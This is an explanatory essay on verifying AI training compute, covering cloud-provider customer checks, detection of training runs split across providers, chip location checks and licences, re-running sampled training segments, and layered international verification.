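Export controls limit who can buy chips, and reporting thresholds determine which training runs developers must report, but neither shows whether the reported figures are true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the United States, the European Union and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Evidence could come from the companies that rent out chips, the chips themselves or the records of a training run, and splitting a run affects each source differently.

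### What a cloud provider can see

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require these providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must identify theirs. Before a customer used more than a set amount of computation, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its real owners. It would also ask what the chips are for and whether the customer will sublet them. The provider would keep records, report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse customers that the rules exclude. A provider can withdraw a customer's access to chips at any time, which is impossible once the chips have been exported to that customer.

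The provider would measure computation in chip-hours, which it already records for billing, so it wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code. An H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed carries out about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations in an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 7 million chip-hours.

Establishing what the customer is doing with the chips is harder. Customers can misstate their purpose, and some providers sell services that they have no technical means of inspecting. Power use and network traffic offer clues. Ansari reports that software using such measurements recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that disguise has a physical limit, because the backward pass takes about twice as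 much computation as the forward pass and so uses more energy. The paper also warns that checks for split runs fail if individual providers can't recognise training on their own machines.

### Why one provider sees only a fragment

Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among five cloud providers. Each provider bills about 2.1 million chip-hours, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If providers must report customers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, none of them has to report this developer.

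*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a provider can fairly easily detect a run split across its own data centres, because it has the records of all of them. The paper considers a split across providers much harder to detect, but also hard to arrange, since a developer might need more than ten providers with enough capacity. The difficulty of arranging it depends on every piece being large, but a Covenant-72B peer needed only one server with eight chips, which far more companies can supply. Ansari cites a calculation by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, that the training of the open model BLOOM could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

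Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a procedure to add such pieces together:

1. The provider records each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above the limits on all three counts as training, and a job above any of them counts as possible training. The limit for operations is far below the legal threshold, for example 10²⁴ if the law says 10²⁶.
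2. For each customer, the software adds up suspicious jobs that ran one after another, in case the customer passed a half-trained model from one job to the next.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
4. It flags the customer for inspection if Σ Cᵢ ≥ C or (Σ Cᵢ) / T ≥ R.

Here Cᵢ is the number of operations in job i, T is the time the jobs span and C is the legal threshold. R is a speed at which training a leading model would take at least three years. Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs. The customer therefore can't bring a large job below the limits by disguising it, but can do so by splitting it into enough pieces.

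The procedure's main weakness is that it adds up jobs by customer. Identity checks may reveal the common owner if one developer rents through five shell companies. But five genuine partners who each rent their own chips have no common owner, so only the traffic between them shows that they are working together.

Seferis and Fist argue that this traffic would stand out, because training a leading model would still involve exchanging a lot of data even after a thousandfold reduction. Covenant-72B makes this less certain. If the limit D were a thousandth of the traffic in ordinary data parallelism, a peer's uploads would have fallen below it, because they were 4,400 times smaller than usual. Its downloads would have exceeded the limit, because each peer fetched about 17 updates a round, making downloads only about 260 times smaller than usual. But the peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare's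 storage service, so a cloud provider would have seen a customer communicating with a storage company, and would have needed that company's records to find the other peers.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails altogether if the sites exchange almost nothing, as when a model's experts are trained separately and combined at the end. FlexOlmo works this way, although only with models much smaller than the leading ones. Seferis and Fist also did not test the method on real cloud workloads, so the case for it is theoretical so far.

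### What sharing between providers would add

If providers pooled their records, someone could add up the 2.1 million chip-hours from each of the five. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data each site exchanges and with which internet addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. The pool would need each large job's dates, chip-hours and connections, and a customer code that is the same across all providers. Somebody would therefore need to hold the key that links codes to names.

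Sharing can expose confidential information even if the names stay secret. Few companies rent tens of thousands of chips at once, so the size and timing of a job can reveal who is training a model and when it might be ready. Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop models, so this information is valuable to them as competitors. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges, and ask the government to publish guidance. Providers could report to a regulator instead of to one another, but the regulator would hold a sensitive database that could leak or be misused. A run can also cross borders, so several governments would have to agree to share information.

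The United States has moved away from such a scheme. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required cloud providers to verify foreign customers and report those that trained large models. California's and New York's newer laws apply to developers, not the companies that rent them chips. A scheme limited to cloud providers would also not cover developers that own their chips.

A new reporting duty would also need enforcement. From 1972, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but few complied until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

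### Locating and restricting chips

Checks built into chips would also reach machines that a developer owns. The simplest one establishes where a chip is. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for a round trip of t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres satisfies

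d ≤ 200 × t / 2

If a landmark receives the chip's answer 10 milliseconds after sending its query, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A landmark in Singapore could show this way that a chip is not in mainland China, since even Hainan, an island province in the far south, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China. Several landmarks can narrow down the location further.

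An owner can delay the chip's answer, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, the owner would have to extract the key and put it in a machine near the landmark, so the check's security depends on protecting the key. Ansari cites a study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimating that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. H100s already have security features that could support the check in software, though stronger protection against tampering would need new hardware.

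Splitting a run doesn't interfere with this check, because it tests each chip separately. But the check can't show which chips are working together. It is more useful combined with the chip register that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends, since a regulator could then see whether registered chips are where their owners say.

A time-limited licence would go further and control whether a chip can be used at all. The chip would periodically need a new cryptographic permission, and would slow down or stop without one. In one RAND design, it would drop to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Another design, by James Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together the blocks would take up about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors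 on an H100.

A licence could also limit the number of operations a chip performs. With an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, an H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed could run for about 29 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use up a thousand such licences, even if the developer split it across many sites. But if fifty owners applied for the licences separately, the issuer might not realise that they were for a single model.

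Licences require new chips, and someone has to control the permissions. If the United States controls them, other countries may refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government can switch off. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments, but this could delay permissions for legitimate users.

A "fixed set" would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a pre-approved group, and slowly with all others. One proposal limits communication outside the group to 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second. The links between data centres in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, so this limit would hardly have slowed the exchange between sites. A fixed set could still restrict how large a model each group can hold, but low-communication training has removed much of its purpose. Ansari also rates the chip-level version as speculative.

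American legislation has focused on chip smuggling rather than split training runs. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported advanced chips, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act proposed rewards for informants. Neither measure would reveal to a regulator that several lawful sites were training one model.

### Re-running a sample of the training

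Training records could show what the chips computed. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which a developer saves evidence during training that others can check later. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for regulators in 2023. In outline, a check works like this:

1. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume training.
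2. It computes a hash of each checkpoint and of the training data in the order of use. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It gives the hashes to the inspector during the run. This commits the developer to the files without revealing them.
4. The inspector later picks some segments of the run at random. The developer supplies the checkpoints and data for these, and the inspector compares them with the hashes.
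5. A trusted computer repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares its result θ′ with the saved weights θ. The segment passes if ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ τ.

The tolerance τ is necessary because chips round numbers differently. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of a training run's segments are false, checking 60 segments at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. If 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 45 per cent. For a run with 1,000 segments, 60 checks take about 6 per cent of the original computation.

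These probabilities assume that a false segment always fails the test, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a developer might construct data or code that passes even though the claimed training never took place. They list better tests for such fakes among open research problems.

A run split using the original DiLoCo is fairly easy to check this way. Each site trains alone for hundreds of steps from a known starting point, so an inspector can repeat one site's work without the others. Merging takes so little computation that the inspector could repeat every merge.

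Asynchronous training is harder to repeat because the result depends on when each update arrives. Suppose a local step halves a weight and a merged update subtracts 2 from it. Starting from 10, the weight becomes 4 if the update arrives before the step, and 3 if it arrives afterwards. Such differences occur across billions of weights, and later steps build on them. Google's event tape solves this for a run under one company's control. Where sites have different owners, the coordinator would have to collect at least these records:

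| Record | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the code, settings and starting weights | Begin from the right place |
| Hashes of each site's data, in order of use | Detect data that the site replaced later |
| Hashes of each site's checkpoints | Choose a segment and repeat it |
| The updates in each merge, with their versions and shares | Repeat the merge |
| The local step at which each merged update arrived | Apply it at the right moment |
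| Rejected updates, failures, departures and chip-hours | Add up the computation of the whole run |

Each site should sign its own entries, so that the coordinator can't alter them unnoticed. Hashes take almost no space, but the files they are computed from are large. The compressed updates merged into Covenant-72B total about 180 terabytes, and keeping them all would be enough to reconstruct the shared weights after every round. Repeating a peer's local training would also require its optimiser's state and its store of unsent changes, which together take nearly 900 gigabytes per peer per round at 32 bits a number. Keeping these for every merged update would take some 80 petabytes. An inspector could reduce this by choosing, soon after each round, which segments to check and letting the peers delete the rest.

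Participants may also be unwilling or unable to help. A hospital may not be allowed to hand over the records its site trained on. A peer may have left months ago and deleted its files. If the sites use different chips, the inspector may have to accept a larger tolerance, which makes fakes harder to detect. Covenant AI also let peers change their settings and add text, so repeating the assigned work would not have reproduced an honest peer's update.

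For sensitive data, Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" in which the inspector controls the machines and the owner controls what information leaves the room. The inspector might learn only whether a segment passed. If a consortium's members can't let their data leave their sites, each site would need such a cluster, or at least a small trusted machine. TOPLOC is much lighter but checks only the text a model produces, so it can't replace a record of how the weights changed.

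### Six layers of verification

A perfect training record can't prove that the developer did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work happened as described, confirming that it obeyed the rules, ruling out secret work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden chips. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors perform worst.

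They identify six layers of checks. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks, so that one can catch what another misses:

| Layer | How it works | What a split run changes |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Someone has to combine the records from all sites |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data passing between chips | Every site needs taps, and so do the links between sites |
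| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work, and re-run samples | Each site needs its own sensors and records |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | More people take part, but each may know only one site |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | They can compare accounts from different sites |
| Intelligence agencies | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | There are more people and messages to target, but smaller sites to find |

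The sensor layer can reveal secret work at a known site. Suppose a site declares 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of top speed, its H100s would need 2.1 million chip-hours. If the meters record 3 million, 0.9 million are unexplained, enough for another 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But an honest site that reached only 28 per cent of top speed would have the same total. An inspector therefore needs a good estimate of each site's efficiency, and a consortium with mixed hardware requires many separate estimates.

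Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, including chips spread across many sites if one organisation controls them. If a run is split across fairly small clusters, they expect chip custody checks and staff reports to keep working, but inspectors searching for hidden buildings would struggle. A network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine the technical layers, which focus on AI chips. The personnel layers might still work because so many people would be involved. This is plausible for a secret project run by an organisation, but less so for a network whose contributors lend machines without knowing what the others do.

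Researchers disagree about how soon the technical layers could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need dedicated monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues agree that the layers are plausible, but expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until research has progressed substantially.

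Ansari's feasibility ratings explain some of the difference. He sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels, using published literature rather than new tests. Billing records and physical inspections are usable now. Customer checks, chip registers and software location checks need further engineering. Proofs of training, tamper-resistant licences and operation counters that can resist a hostile owner still need research. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Counters and similar hardware could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Existing chips would remain in use in the meantime, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

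Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable, as long as breaking it would cost companies more than complying. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, so inspectors should be able to detect tampering afterwards. This is a realistic aim for thousands of chips at declared sites, but it doesn't protect against a government that secretly weakens the design before the chips leave the factory.

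### Proving compliance and catching evasion

A consortium such as Project Tapestry could start with training records, because they need no new chips. It might use them to prove that its model stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, or that a member trained only on permitted data. Each site would sign its records, and an auditor would re-run a sample of the training. Members could also give the auditor their cloud bills and power readings. These checks would let members check one another and give the coordinator evidence for the compute total it has to report under the EU's AI Act.

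A narrow claim is much easier to verify than a broad one. The consortium can show that a particular model came from the declared data and computation by proving only what it did. But to show that none of its members is secretly training a more powerful version, it also has to account for all their other chips.

A developer that wants to hide a run will not keep honest records, so the evidence has to come from someone else. Cloud reporting works without the customer's consent but depends on the providers. Licences depend on manufacturers building them into chips before sale. If a government is hiding the run and controls both the providers and the factories, other countries must rely mainly on their intelligence services and any informants they can reach.

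Open networks are in between, because their organisers may be willing to prove what they did but have no authority over contributors who leave or refuse to share their files. The organisers have some influence through payment. Gauntlet already lowers the scores of peers whose updates arrive late, and a future network could do the same to peers who don't submit signed records. An inspector could then re-run a sample of the peers' work while they still had the files.
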